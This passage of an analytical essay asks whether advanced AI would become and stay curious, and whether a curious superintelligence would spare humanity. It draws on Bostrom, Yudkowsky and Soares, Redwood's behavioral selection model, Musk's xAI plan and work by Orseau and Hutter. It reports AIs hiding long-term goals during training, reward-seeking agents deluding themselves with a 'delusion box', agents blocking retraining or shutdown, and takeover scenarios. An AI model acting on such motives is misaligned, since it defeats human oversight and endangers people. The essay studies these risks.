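An AI would have even less reason to adopt a curiosity drive, because it already gets the practical benefits of curiosity without one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the drive to a drug that makes people feel delighted whenever they open a car door. People already open car doors when they want to drive somewhere, so the drug wouldn't make them better at buying groceries. It might make them worse at it if they became addicted to opening and closing the door without getting in. Even an AI that wanted to feel good would have no reason to make the feeling depend on investigating things. It could attach the feeling to something it preferred, or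 feel good all the time.

All of this assumes that an agent judges changes to itself by its current goals. Bostrom, building on work by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, argues that an agent would tend to do so because a future outcome it wants now is more likely to happen if the agent still wants it later. He thinks software agents' reason to preserve their goals is in a sense more basic than their reason to survive. An agent that can copy itself may not mind losing one copy, as long as something with the same goals carries on.

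People don't always guard their goals this way. Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child, expecting to love the child for its own sake, although she doesn't particularly like children now. She may already have had a further goal, such as becoming the kind of person who loves someone that much. People also let their goals drift because they don't know exactly what those goals are, and an AI with vague or conflicting goals might do the same. A refusal like the cube maximizer's is most plausible in an agent that knows what it wants and can predict what the change would do.

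### Curiosity as a tool

The cube maximizer also assumes that becoming curious would lower its output. This could be false for an agent with limited abilities. The forgetful bird that Singh, Lewis and colleagues simulated ate far more worms when most of its reward was for novelty than when its only reward was for eating. A cube maximizer as limited as the bird could have a good reason to make itself curious, even though it cared only about cubes.

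Suppose curiosity would use up a fraction *d* of the agent's resources on questions that don't help to make cubes, but would also lead to discoveries that raise its output from the remaining resources by a fraction *g*. The agent would end up with more cubes if

$$(1-d)(1+g) > 1$$

If curiosity used 5% of the resources, the discoveries would have to raise output by more than about 5.3%. Only discoveries the agent wouldn't have made anyway count towards *g*. An agent already good at estimating the value of information would make most of the useful discoveries without the drive, so *g* might be very small for a superintelligence.

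The benefit would also level off once the agent had made the main discoveries, while the drawback would last as long as the drive did. A cube maximizer would therefore prefer a temporary drive, or one with limited influence. It could use a bonus for novelty when choosing experiments, as AlphaZero does when choosing which moves to examine, without counting novelty as part of success. It could also build a separate curious machine to do its research and switch it off afterwards. But then it would have to make sure that this machine, which would have its own goals, didn't resist or escape.

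In a few situations an agent might adopt curiosity as a terminal goal. Bostrom points out that agents can gain from changing their goals when others can see what those goals are. Suppose several AIs pool their research and accept only partners who will keep contributing after they stop benefiting. An agent might make itself value discovery permanently so that the others would let it join. People might also give more power to an AI that was truly curious. In either case pretending would usually be easier, so the agent would have a reason to change only if others could detect the pretense.

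Bostrom also mentions agents that already have goals about their own goals. An AI that wanted to love knowledge would take the curiosity pill, but something would first have to give it that wish.

### How training can turn a means into an end

Training is a more likely source of a curiosity drive, because it can produce one whether or not the AI wants it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language models may end up valuing some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. They say an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information. Their imaginary AI wants 200 things, including code that uses memory elegantly. This taste once helped the AI with some other goal, and training fixed it in place before the AI outgrew that goal.

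This can happen because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to a rewarded action. Suppose an AI is fixing a program, opens an odd-looking log file and finds the cause of the bug. It may have opened the file because it worked out that the file could explain the failure, or because it tends to look at anything odd. The reward strengthens whichever of these led it to open the file. Natural selection similarly favoured animals that explored, whether or not they understood why exploring was useful.

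*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, published in 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offers a way to predict which motives will prevail in training. It treats an AI as a collection of "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence what the AI does. A pattern gains influence if it leads to actions that cause training to strengthen it. A motive is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will bring about a certain result. According to the model, a motive does well in training to the extent that pursuing that result increases the motive's influence in the finished AI.

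In a simple version of the model, where survival depends only on reward, several kinds of AI could do equally well. One wants reward, or something very close to it. Another has an unrelated long-term goal and behaves well in training so that it will later have the power to pursue it. A third has a mix of motives that together happen to produce the rewarded behaviour.

A curiosity drive would fit most naturally into the patchwork. Curiosity leads to reward indirectly, by helping an AI complete tasks. The Redwood article says that motives that are useful in this way, such as gathering resources in a coding task, can't earn the maximum reward by themselves. For example, an AI that wanted only to find things out might read every file without fixing the bug it was asked to fix.

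Whether training would favour a drive over a more careful policy depends on how well the AI can judge what is worth investigating. Suppose the AI completes half its tasks when it ignores everything odd. On 80% of tasks, investigating raises its chance of success from 50% to 70%. On the other 20%, investigating wastes time and lowers the chance to 30%. The results would be:

| What the AI does | Tasks completed |
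|---|---|
| Never investigates | 50% |
| Always investigates | 62% |
| Investigates only when it helps | 66% |
| Tries to judge when it helps, but is wrong 30% of the time | 60% |

Deciding case by case whether to investigate is better only if the AI is wrong less than 20% of the time. An AI that misjudges 30% of cases would do better to investigate everything. Training therefore tends to favour an indiscriminate drive when investigating usually helps and the AI is bad at recognising when it won't. Engineers can make such a drive more likely by adding an intrinsic reward.

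As its judgment improves, the AI could do better without the drive, but training might not remove it. A difference between 62% and 66% is only a weak training signal. The AI might also develop a second motive that restrains the drive when it would do harm, and the two together could earn nearly as much reward as careful judgment. The drive would then remain and could become more influential in a new situation where the second motive didn't apply.

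The Redwood article also discusses influences other than reward. Acting on a simple urge is faster than reasoning from a distant goal, which favours a patchwork of motives. Language models also start out by imitating human writing, and later training hasn't so far fully shifted them to the behaviour that would earn the most reward. Since curious people wrote much of what the models imitate, the models might have some curiosity before that later training begins.

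Other influences work against a patchwork of narrow motives. When an AI can see what would earn reward on an unfamiliar task, but none of its narrow motives leads it to do that, training pushes it towards more general motives, such as wanting reward. Curiosity may survive this better than most narrow motives, because an unfamiliar task gives a curious AI more to investigate. Developers also test models before releasing them, and they might retrain one that kept leaving its task to look at irrelevant files.

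A means can also turn into an end if both lead to the same behavior throughout training. An AI might begin by investigating things only to complete its tasks, with some part of it that stops the investigation when it no longer helps. If investigating helps on every training task, that part never affects what the AI does, and it could gradually disappear. The AI would then investigate whether or not it helped. The Redwood article describes this process in an AI that pursues reward as a means for so long that it comes to want reward for its own sake. If the same thing can happen with curiosity, developers could make it less likely by including many training tasks where investigating wastes time.

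*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), a follow-up to the first article, stresses that AIs with different motives can behave identically in training and very differently afterwards. It compares them to people, who vary in curiosity. Very curious people are more likely to become researchers and to change fields in search of new puzzles, although nothing like a research career existed when the trait evolved. Similarly, two AIs might both investigate every fault in a data centre, one because it cares only about keeping the machines running and the other because it is curious. If they fixed the last fault, the first would have nothing left to investigate, while the second might start taking working machines apart.

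Yudkowsky and Soares expect that any drive an AI acquired would very likely not be exactly like human curiosity. This cautious claim is probably right. A drive formed during training on coding tasks might strongly attract the AI to error messages and missing documentation but leave it with no interest in why the sky is blue. A partial resemblance is still quite possible, particularly in an AI that learned first from human writing.

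### Would a curious AI stay curious?

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that began with a curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation if it could. This seems at first to conflict with the idea that an AI would preserve its goals. If a cube maximizer would refuse to become happy because it would then make fewer cubes, a curious AI should refuse to lose its curiosity because it would then find out less.

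Both predictions can be right, because they apply to different AIs. Suppose a medical AI investigates everything odd out of habit, but cares only about how many diseases it cures. It reviews its work and finds that a quarter of its investigations never helped to cure anything. It would cure more diseases without the habit, so the AI has no reason to protect the habit. Bostrom's argument for goal preservation covers only terminal goals, and he expects intelligent agents to change their instrumental goals routinely as they learn.

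A second medical AI might care about cures and also about understanding disease for its own sake. It would judge a future with the same number of cures but less understanding to be worse. It would therefore refuse to give up its interest in understanding, even if losing it would make the AI more efficient at finding cures. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for such an AI when they say that limited resources push AIs towards more efficient ways of gathering information "if they don't otherwise prefer doing it in an emotional way".

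Even the second AI might not keep its curiosity in the original form. If it wants to understand as much as possible, an urge to look at every odd detail isn't a very good way to achieve that. It might get rid of the urge and plan its research carefully instead, much as a historian who loves the past might block news sites on her computer. Goal preservation would protect its love of understanding, but it would protect the urge only if the AI also valued having the urge, or enjoyed following it and cared about that enjoyment.

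People differ in how they feel about their own drives. A smoker may wish she could lose her craving for cigarettes, while someone who loves food would hate to lose her appetite. Most people are glad to be curious, but training could make an AI curious without making it glad to be. Such an AI might wish to lose its curiosity, as the smoker wishes to lose her craving.

A real AI may not fit either description neatly. Its curiosity might affect both which plans it considers and how it rates them, and it might have no clear list of terminal goals to check. It would then have to work out what it valued, and the answer might depend on which motives most influenced its thinking at the time. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says that the original model leaves out this kind of reflection, which may turn out to be the main cause of AIs' motives. The selection model is therefore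 least useful for the AIs that are most able to change themselves.

An AI might also keep curiosity as a goal but do little to pursue it. Suppose the second medical AI values ten discoveries made for their own sake as much as one cure, and that a discovery takes as many resources as a cure. As long as there are diseases left to cure, it will put all its resources into cures and make only the discoveries that help to find them. If the remaining diseases became so rare or mild that a cure was worth less than a tenth of what it was before, the AI would switch to discoveries. Bostrom adds that an agent may delete part of its goals if storing and processing that part takes too many resources, given how unlikely it is to matter.

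Developers may also influence whether an AI keeps its curiosity drive. Byrnes suggests switching the drive off once the AI can reason about its own thinking. That should work well on the first medical AI, which would be glad to lose the drive, but the second would have a reason to stop developers from removing it.

### Does competition make thinking an end in itself?

The arguments so far assume the orthogonality thesis, which Yudkowsky defines in *Orthogonality Thesis* as the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. In its strong form, the thesis adds that such an agent needs no complications beyond whatever makes the goal itself hard to achieve. If aliens paid people a million dollars for every paperclip, they would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips, so an agent that simply wanted paperclips could work it out too.

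Land rejects this. Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains and criticises his position in *Book review: Xenosystems* (2024). Land starts from the instrumental goals that Omohundro expects advanced AIs to share, such as gaining resources and becoming more efficient. In a passage that Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land notes that even supporters of orthogonality admit that these values come with advanced intelligence. He goes further and says they are the only real purposes. In his words, "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." As minds become more intelligent, he expects them to want above all to become more intelligent still, a desire he calls the "will-to-think".

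Land illustrates this by changing a thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee the killings and opposes them. Land thinks this case is too easy. He imagines a pill that would make someone vastly more intelligent but might also change her values in ways she couldn't predict. He argues that refusing it means trusting something else more than intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing, and he thinks nothing else deserves that trust. Taylor says she would take the pill.

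A cube maximizer might also take Land's pill, to make more cubes. Suppose the pill would let it make 100 times as many cubes if its goal survived, and none if it didn't. With a 5% chance that the goal survived, the pill would still multiply the expected number of cubes by five. The AI would want to test the pill on a copy first, and it would look for a safer way to become more intelligent, but it could knowingly accept a 95% chance of losing its goal. So an agent can take the pill without valuing intelligence for its own sake, and a drive to preserve its goals doesn't guarantee that they will last.

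Land also argues that anyone who ranks another value above thinking undermines her own position, because she has to think to defend the ranking. But a person can rely on something without caring about it most, as a surgeon relies on her scalpel but cares more about her patient.

A more recent version of Land's view depends less on philosophy and more on evolution. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), by a writer who uses the name lumpenspace, accepts that a superintelligence might not share human morality and that very strange minds are possible. But it argues that an AI that kept improving itself would not stay attached to a goal as simple as making paperclips. To keep that goal, the AI would have to keep translating "paperclip" into new terms as its understanding of physics changed, and refuse improvements that would weaken its attachment, all while competing with AIs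 that pursued intelligence and power directly. An older essay, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stay up for a while, but it will eventually fall and won't get back up by itself.

As evidence, lumpenspace points to how human drives have changed. An urge to explore the next valley has become a project to map the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. Humans also use birth control and devote their lives to mathematics, so they aren't trying to leave as many descendants as possible. Land uses this to argue that no outside goal can control an intelligent mind, while Yudkowsky uses it to argue that people will struggle to give AIs the goals they intend. The human case is good evidence that a creature can come to want a useful behaviour for its own sake. But it doesn't show that the result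 is always a love of intelligence, since humans still love sugar and gossip.

The main reply to the argument from competition is that competition selects agents for what they do, whatever their reasons. Suppose two AIs can each increase their resources by 10% a year. If one uses 1% of each year's growth to make paperclips, it grows by only 9.9% a year. After 1,000 years its rival will be about 2.5 times as large, and after 10,000 years about 9,000 times as large. But an intelligent paperclip maximizer would foresee this, so it would put everything into growth and research, as its rival did, and make its paperclips once it was safe. Taylor similarly thinks that an AI with human-friendly goals and a paperclip maximizer would agree about most of what to do for the first few million years.

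Lumpenspace's essay accepts that an AI can be curious in its behaviour without valuing curiosity for its own sake, but says this doesn't settle which kinds of minds will last through repeated changes to themselves. If the competition never ended, the paperclip maximizer might have to wait forever to make paperclips, and a goal that never affects behaviour could disappear through copying errors or careless redesign. An AI could guard against that by keeping a protected record of its goal and checking its copies against it. The record needn't take up much room, so competition would put little pressure on the AI to delete it. It is harder to say whether the record could preserve the goal's meaning through large changes in the AI's understanding, and this is where lumpenspace's argument is strongest.

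Competition might also end if one AI became powerful enough to stop any rival from appearing. Its goals would then face no outside selection. In the essay, lumpenspace calls this the strongest objection, and answers that keeping permanent control would be a very difficult problem that required constant thinking. But again, the AI could do that thinking just to keep control, without wanting to think for its own sake. Taylor doesn't see how anything would defeat a superintelligence with a fixed goal if one already existed, though she is much less sure that anyone could build one. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, she notes that the usual mathematical accounts of an ideal agent don't specify its goals, which counts against the idea that all goals converge as intelligence grows.

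Competition may not favour intelligence. One reader of lumpenspace's essay pointed out that ants are very successful, and suggested that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing AIs might beat a few brilliant ones. Lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with humans for control of the future, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. Lumpenspace also gives examples of what would count against the essay's view, such as AIs that pursue intelligence routinely losing to AIs with narrow, rigid goals. Nobody has yet watched self-improving AIs compete for long enough to find out whether this happens.

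Land's prediction could also come true without producing anything like human curiosity. An AI that spent 1% of its growth studying beetles because it found them interesting would fall behind, just like the paperclip maximizer that starts spending on paperclips too early. Unless studying beetles made it more intelligent or more powerful, a rival with no interest in them would outgrow it at the same rate. A mind that wanted only to become more intelligent would study computer design and mathematics hard, and would ignore any subject that couldn't help it think.

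## Would a curious superintelligence keep people alive and well?

Elon Musk thinks that a superintelligence that became curious and stayed that way would be good for people. He founded the AI company xAI in 2023 with the mission of understanding the universe, and he has argued ever since that an AI with that mission would want to see what becomes of humanity. Most of his critics also like curiosity, but they doubt that it would protect anyone.

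### Musk's proposal

In 2023 Musk said that a maximally curious AI would be on humanity's side because humanity is "just much more interesting than not". He said that Mars is much less interesting than Earth. Scott Alexander quotes these remarks in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Musk preferred making an AI curious to programming it with a moral code, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI taught to be good might become the exact opposite.

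Musk gave a fuller version of this argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He said that a mind has to be curious and has to exist to understand the universe, so an AI with this mission should want there to be more intelligence, of more kinds, for longer. It should also be curious about where humanity will go, which it can find out only if humanity continues. He argued that killing everyone would gain the AI a tiny number of extra robots, all identical, but it would lose whatever it could have learned from people. In July, in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he said that making AI as truth-seeking and curious as possible matters most for AI safety, and that such an AI would foster humanity.

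Musk says these are probabilities, not certainties. He expects AI to exceed the combined intelligence of all humans in about five years, and he doesn't think people can control something that much smarter than they are. He thinks they can only choose which values to give it, and he can't think of a better one than wanting to understand the universe. His position is harder to dismiss for this reason, since his plan could be the best one available even if it might fail.

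Schmidhuber expects advanced AIs to be fascinated by life, at least as long as they don't fully understand it. But he expects most of them to be more interested in one another and in outer space, where there is far more energy and material than on Earth.

Curiosity would protect people only if developers could give an AI the right kind. The AI would have to find studying humans more interesting than anything else it could do with the same resources, and that interest would have to last. The best way to study humans would also have to leave them alive, free and well.

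### Giving an AI the right kind of curiosity

Alexander thinks nobody knows how to do this. Suppose xAI rewards an AI whenever its behavior looks curious. The AI uncovers lost Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune, and passes every test of curiosity its makers can think of. But it may have learned a slightly different goal, such as knowing the nature and position of every atom in the solar system, with extra weight for the ones humans find interesting. Once it was powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system so that it could be certain it knew everything about it.

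In his other examples, an AI curious only about things that already exist might stop people from having children, since children would add complications it had no interest in. One that measured interest by complexity might replace people with random noise, which would be the noisy-television problem on a much larger scale. He suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity are best satisfied by something people would find very boring.

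Yudkowsky found such a flaw in Schmidhuber's theory, which rewards a machine for learning to compress its experience. He pointed out that a machine could earn this reward by building a device that produces data for it to decode. Suppose the device picks a secret 256-bit key and uses it to generate a billion bits that look random. Without the key, the machine can't find any pattern, so it needs a billion bits to store what it has seen. Then the device reveals the key. The machine can now replace the record with the key and a short program, which earns it a reward of nearly a billion bits. The device then picks a new key and repeats the process.

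People would have trouble competing with this. Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day for 80 years, at about ten bits a word, produces fewer than five billion bits of speech, and only some of those would be compressible. A laptop could generate that much coded data in seconds. Schmidhuber's rule for boredom doesn't help, because each new key saves as much as the last. A designer could try to rule out rewards for data that the machine helped produce, but that would also rule out rewards for experiments.

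Yudkowsky and Soares think that xAI has already shown how hard it is to give an AI a particular motive. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, also from their supplement, describes what happened when the company told its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as it could support them. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk tried changing its instructions, then complained that the problem was in the underlying model. He also said that Grok had been too eager to please.

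This is good evidence that telling a chatbot to be frank won't make it care about the truth. It is weaker evidence about a future AI that developers train to be curious from the start. Musk told the Dwarkesh Podcast that later training will consist largely of testing an AI's work against reality, since nobody can fool physics. A rocket with a design error blows up whatever its designer believes. Dwarkesh Patel, the host, replied that an AI could be right about physics and still lie to people about what it had built, and that some excellent physicists worked for the Nazis. Musk answered that scientists trapped in a bad system don't necessarily believe in it. That may be true, but one sincere Nazi who was good at physics would be enough for Patel's point. Patel named Werner Heisenberg as an enthusiastic Nazi, which many historians would dispute.

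Alexander accepts that installing the right goal is a problem for every AI company, but he thinks a plan built on curiosity makes it worse in some ways. Developers can test an obedient AI on ordinary office work long before it becomes dangerous, but it isn't clear what work a maximally curious one would do. They might also want to ask an AI slightly smarter than themselves to help solve the problem, and a curious AI might prefer to study insects. They also couldn't easily change their minds. Musk could order an obedient AI to be curious and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people, but he wouldn't have that control over an AI made curious from the start.

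Musk would presumably answer that no one can keep a superintelligence obedient anyway. But then a mistake in how he specified its curiosity would be permanent.

### Competition from everything else an AI could make

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that even if xAI gets the drive right, and the AI likes what people would call interesting, it could still find something far more interesting to do with the matter and energy that humans use. It could build other minds to study or talk to, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans were the most fascinating minds anyone could make. Alexander imagines an AI that has studied human happiness for a thousand years and starts to wonder about intelligent lizard-people.

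Patel raised the same objection with Musk on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Musk had said that humans are more interesting than rocks. Patel agreed but asked whether humans were more interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into. Musk replied that an AI should care about variety as well as quantity, because one more robot of a familiar kind adds very little and there is only one humanity. Patel then suggested that the AI could make a million different kinds of robot.

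Musk is right that sparing humanity could take few resources. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI with the rest of the solar system would give up little by leaving people that share. But it might still not spare them, because it would compare leaving Earth to people with using it for the best project it hadn't yet found room for.

Suppose a curious superintelligence scores projects by how much it expects to learn per tonne of material, and leaving humanity alone scores 50. It starts with projects that score 1,000 and works its way down. If it runs out of projects that score more than 50 before it runs out of other planets, it leaves Earth as it is. If it can always think of another project that scores 51, it will eventually want Earth's material too. Musk's identical robots are an example of the first case, and Patel's million kinds are an example of the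 second. A superintelligence would presumably be good at thinking of new projects, which favours Patel.

The AI also might not leave Earth's resources until last. Its first factories and power stations would be here, so it would want this planet's resources while it had few others. People might also interfere with it, for instance by building a rival AI. An AI that cared about variety would have some reason to keep people despite this, but the strength of that reason would depend on how much humans in particular fascinated it.

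It is also unclear what the AI would find interesting about humans. Alexander would like to think that people are objectively more interesting than moon rocks, since they are harder to predict and can do more complicated things. But the most complex thing about people might be how their fingerprints form, while their food culture might be a dull consequence of a few kinds of taste receptor. An AI that saw people this way might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone nutrient sludge.

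### How long the interest would last

Schmidhuber expects AIs to be fascinated by life only while they don't fully understand it, and a superintelligence might understand it fully before long. Alexander compares humans with laboratory rats. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to other experiments, such as measuring how long a rat will struggle before it drowns.

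Some people who expect AI to preserve humans think it would take far longer to run out of things to learn from them. One argument is that an AI would strongly want to know what kind of aliens it might meet, since they could be dangerous. Humans would be its best clue to how intelligent life develops, so it could study them for billions of years. But this argument rests on the usefulness of knowledge, so it applies equally to an AI with no curiosity drive. It also gives the AI a reason to study many imaginary civilisations alongside the real one, which is only a single example.

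Much depends on whether the AI is curious about general laws or particular events. A biologist could, at least in principle, finish learning how the heart works, but a sports fan who wants to know who will win always has another season to follow. Musk's argument works best for an AI that, like the fan, wants to see what this particular humanity will do next. Such an AI would always have something to wait for, as long as it kept its curiosity drive.

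However, an AI that enjoyed particular events could watch plenty of others, such as the weather on Jupiter or the wars of the lizard-people. It would need to care more about human events than about these, and making it as curious as possible would not be enough to train it to do so.

### What studying people would involve

Alexander notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely fare well as a result. An AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness. If it found both interesting, it might make half of humanity flourish and keep the other half miserable as a control group. It might also put people in tanks and prod them to see how they reacted.

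A curious superintelligence might not need living people for long. Alexander thinks the efficient way to study humans would be to dissect a few thousand, work out the basic principles, and then run simulations. These could be as crude as the citizens in the city-building game *SimCity*, who are little more than bundles of preferences about traffic. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise the originals, and simulate intelligent life until it grew bored. It would then take the Earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator.

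A defender could reply that experiments like these would ruin what the AI most wanted to see. Caged animals behave differently from wild ones, which is why people who study chimpanzees in the wild try not to disturb them. An AI that wanted to know how a free civilisation develops would have to leave at least one free. This is a good argument against the tanks and the control groups, and also against crude simulations, which leave out whatever the programmer didn't think of. It is less effective against detailed simulations, because an AI that could copy everyone's brain accurately could watch thousands of versions of human history instead of one, and restart any of them from an earlier point.

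Curiosity wouldn't make people well off either. A naturalist who films a lion killing a zebra doesn't usually step in, because that would spoil the observation. An AI that watched humanity in the same way might do nothing about a plague, or might even find the plague the most informative part. An AI that only wanted to observe would have no reason to provide the abundance that Musk predicts for everyone.

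Musk's own comparison raises similar doubts. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel pointed out that humans are trying to understand the universe but aren't helping chimpanzees spread. Musk replied that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but instead created protected areas for them. That is true, and curiosity is probably part of the reason. But curious people have also kept chimpanzees in laboratories and infected them with diseases, and wild chimpanzees are endangered, largely because other people want their land or their meat. When Patel asked if this was the best that humans could hope for, Musk said he thought Grok would care about expanding human civilisation.

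Some people hope instead that an AI would value humans for their historical importance as its creators. Yudkowsky and Soares think it very unlikely that an AI would care about its history in a way that required living people. It might preserve human brains in something like amber, or keep a digital file of how everyone's atoms used to be arranged. In the most plausible story they know of in which people live again, the AI's probes meet distant aliens, who buy a copy of the records and run digital humans for their own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider this a happy ending, though the digital humans could debate whether everyone had really died.

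Some of the disagreement is about what counts as survival. Several people who expect an AI to take a lasting interest in humanity also believe that a simulated person is as real as a living one, so for them a detailed simulation could be a good outcome. Even on that view, a great deal would depend on what happened in the simulation and who could switch it off.

### Curiosity combined with other values

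Most curious people don't harm others to learn about them, because they also have values such as sympathy and respect for other people's wishes. Laws restrain those who lack such values. An AI could also combine curiosity with other values. Alexander says that understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, and objects only to making it the whole plan. In the more distant future, he imagines starting an AI with some good moral principles drawn from human writing and letting it reason its way to better ones, as people did when they came to see that slavery was wrong. For now, he thinks researchers should concentrate on getting AIs to follow orders at all.

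He also doubts that moral training tends to produce the opposite of the intended values, as Musk fears. OpenAI trained ChatGPT very hard against Nazism, and it refused when he tried to get it to praise Hitler. If training did produce opposites, an AI trained to be curious might end up loving boring moon rocks and sterilise the Earth to make more of them.

Musk has in practice moved towards combining curiosity with concern for people. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he would certainly emphasise to Grok that it should expand human consciousness, and he told The Economist that people should try to make sure AI cares about humanity and wants it to be happy. This makes the plan more promising, but an AI that already wants humans to prosper doesn't also need to find them interesting, so curiosity is no longer what protects them.

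Curiosity could even make such an AI less safe. In Byrnes's example of the burning house, care and curiosity conflict. Suppose an AI scores each action on both motives and adds the scores. An experiment that harms a few people scores −10 for care and +12 for curiosity, so the AI runs it. Making the AI care more would stop this experiment, but not one that would teach it twice as much.

A different arrangement would let an AI follow its curiosity only when choosing among actions that people had already accepted for other reasons. University researchers work roughly like this, since an ethics board has to approve a study before it begins, however curious the researcher is. Curiosity might then do some good, because an AI that had decided to treat people well might choose a way of doing so that left them freer to surprise it.

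*Epistle to the Successor* (Chakrabarti, 2025) collects arguments for preserving humanity and the ecosystem that sustains it, based on what an advanced AI might see as its own interests. It updates a document that James Miller and others wrote in 2023. Chakrabarti hopes the text will end up in the data that developers use to train future models. An AI might well learn the arguments this way, but it would act on them only if they appealed to something it already wanted.

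For any of these plans to work, the company that builds superintelligence first would also have to adopt it. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, a forum post, describes a fan of Musk who wasn't worried about human extinction because he expected xAI to win the race and release a maximally curious superintelligence. If another company won, Musk's choice of values would make no difference.

### Agents that want nothing but knowledge

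Mathematicians have studied agents that are curious in an even purer sense than Musk means. They usually start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could describe, gives more weight to the simpler programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but researchers can use it to ask what a goal would lead to if an agent pursued it almost perfectly.

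Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, replaced AIXI's reward with a desire to explore its world completely. The new agent needs no teacher and nobody to hand out rewards. In the earliest version, its utility after a history *h* of actions and observations is

$$u(h) = -\rho(h)$$

Here *ρ(h)* is the total weight that the agent originally gave to the worlds consistent with what it has seen. The agent does best when it rules out as many worlds as possible. Suppose it thinks four worlds are equally likely. An action that has the same result in all four worlds rules out none of them and gives a utility of −1. An action that has a different result in each world leaves only one and gives −1/4, so the agent chooses the second action.

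*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) notes that an agent of this kind behaves like a knowledge-seeker if the worlds contain no randomness. Otherwise it can be drawn to noise, because random results also have low probabilities. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) therefore uses information gain as the utility. It shows that the resulting agent doesn't mistake noise for information, avoids traps it could never escape, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take.

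An agent that can learn what an action would do without taking it could, in principle, find out a lot about people without harming them. But its goal gives it no preference for the harmless method. If it would learn slightly more by dissecting people than by observing them, it would dissect them. The traps it avoids are situations in which it would itself stop learning. A disaster that killed everyone else wouldn't count as a trap unless it left the agent knowing less.

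### Curiosity as a defence against self-deception

Knowledge-seeking agents do have one real advantage. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box", which is any device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations before they reach it. They ask which kinds of agent would use it:

| What the agent wants | What it does with the box |
|---|---|
| Reward | Makes the box show it the highest reward forever |
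| To reach a goal defined by what it observes | Makes the box show it the signs of success |
| To predict its observations correctly | Makes the box show it something perfectly predictable |
| Knowledge | Avoids relying on the box |

A reward-seeking agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists to use it. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1, it will use the box by the time it is about two-thirds sure that there is one. A knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box, because the box runs a program that the agent wrote. The program's output can't help the agent tell apart the many possible worlds that contain such a box. To do that, the agent has to observe the real world.

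Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments", not as rigorous theorems. The argument about knowledge covers an agent that already knows how its world works, and they expect an agent that is still learning to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the most suitable kind for a general AI in the real world.

This is a point in Musk's favour, since an AI that wants to understand the universe would have less reason than others to choose a fantasy over the real world. It doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky's example of data made to be decoded. Ring and Orseau's agent has unlimited computing power, so it would learn little more from a billion bits generated from a short key than from the key itself. A real machine couldn't find the pattern without the key, so if its reward were compression progress, it would still be rewarded for decoding such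 data once it had the key.

Ring and Orseau describe the knowledge-seeking agent as "interested in every part of its environment", which could be bad for bystanders because it gives the agent a reason to interfere with every part. The agent would also protect itself. They find that if the environment can rewrite the agent's code, even a knowledge-seeking agent must prevent this to keep choosing intelligently. It would therefore have to stop people from retraining it or shutting it down. The agent that deludes itself with rewards is no safer, because it ends up caring only about its own survival.

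### Trying everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that enough exploration is fatal. Their agent seeks reward and can't rule out any computable world in advance. They call it asymptotically optimal if, in every such world, it eventually does as well as possible from the position it has reached. An agent stuck at the bottom of a pit can meet this standard, because nothing it could do from there would be better.

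The proof uses very strange worlds that the agent can't rule out. Suppose the agent has pressed a button 1,000 times and nothing good has happened. There is a possible world that has looked exactly like the real one so far, but in which the next press brings the highest possible reward forever. An agent that never pressed the button again would do badly in that world, so it wouldn't be optimal in all of them. The agent therefore has to press again, and after that it has the same reason to press once more. The same reasoning applies to every sequence of actions that a program could specify, so the agent must try them all, over and over.

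If one of those sequences has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has at most about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving 10,000. It is certain to destroy itself eventually unless it loses the opportunity. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that can no longer destroy itself as incapacitated. They compare it to a patient in a mental hospital, where the staff know that even a pen can be dangerous.

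The proof also requires the assumption that the real world isn't a "heaven", a place that offers nearly maximal rewards forever. An agent that had found such a place could safely stop exploring. The assumption seems realistic, and the three best-known agents of this type try everything even if it's false.

The theorem covers any event that the agent's history of actions and observations would reveal, not only the agent's own destruction. It would therefore cover the death of the last human, as long as the agent could detect it. Either the event happens or the agent eventually loses any recurring opportunity to bring it about. Even if the agent had nothing against people, it would keep trying every dangerous experiment available in case the next attempt led to heaven.

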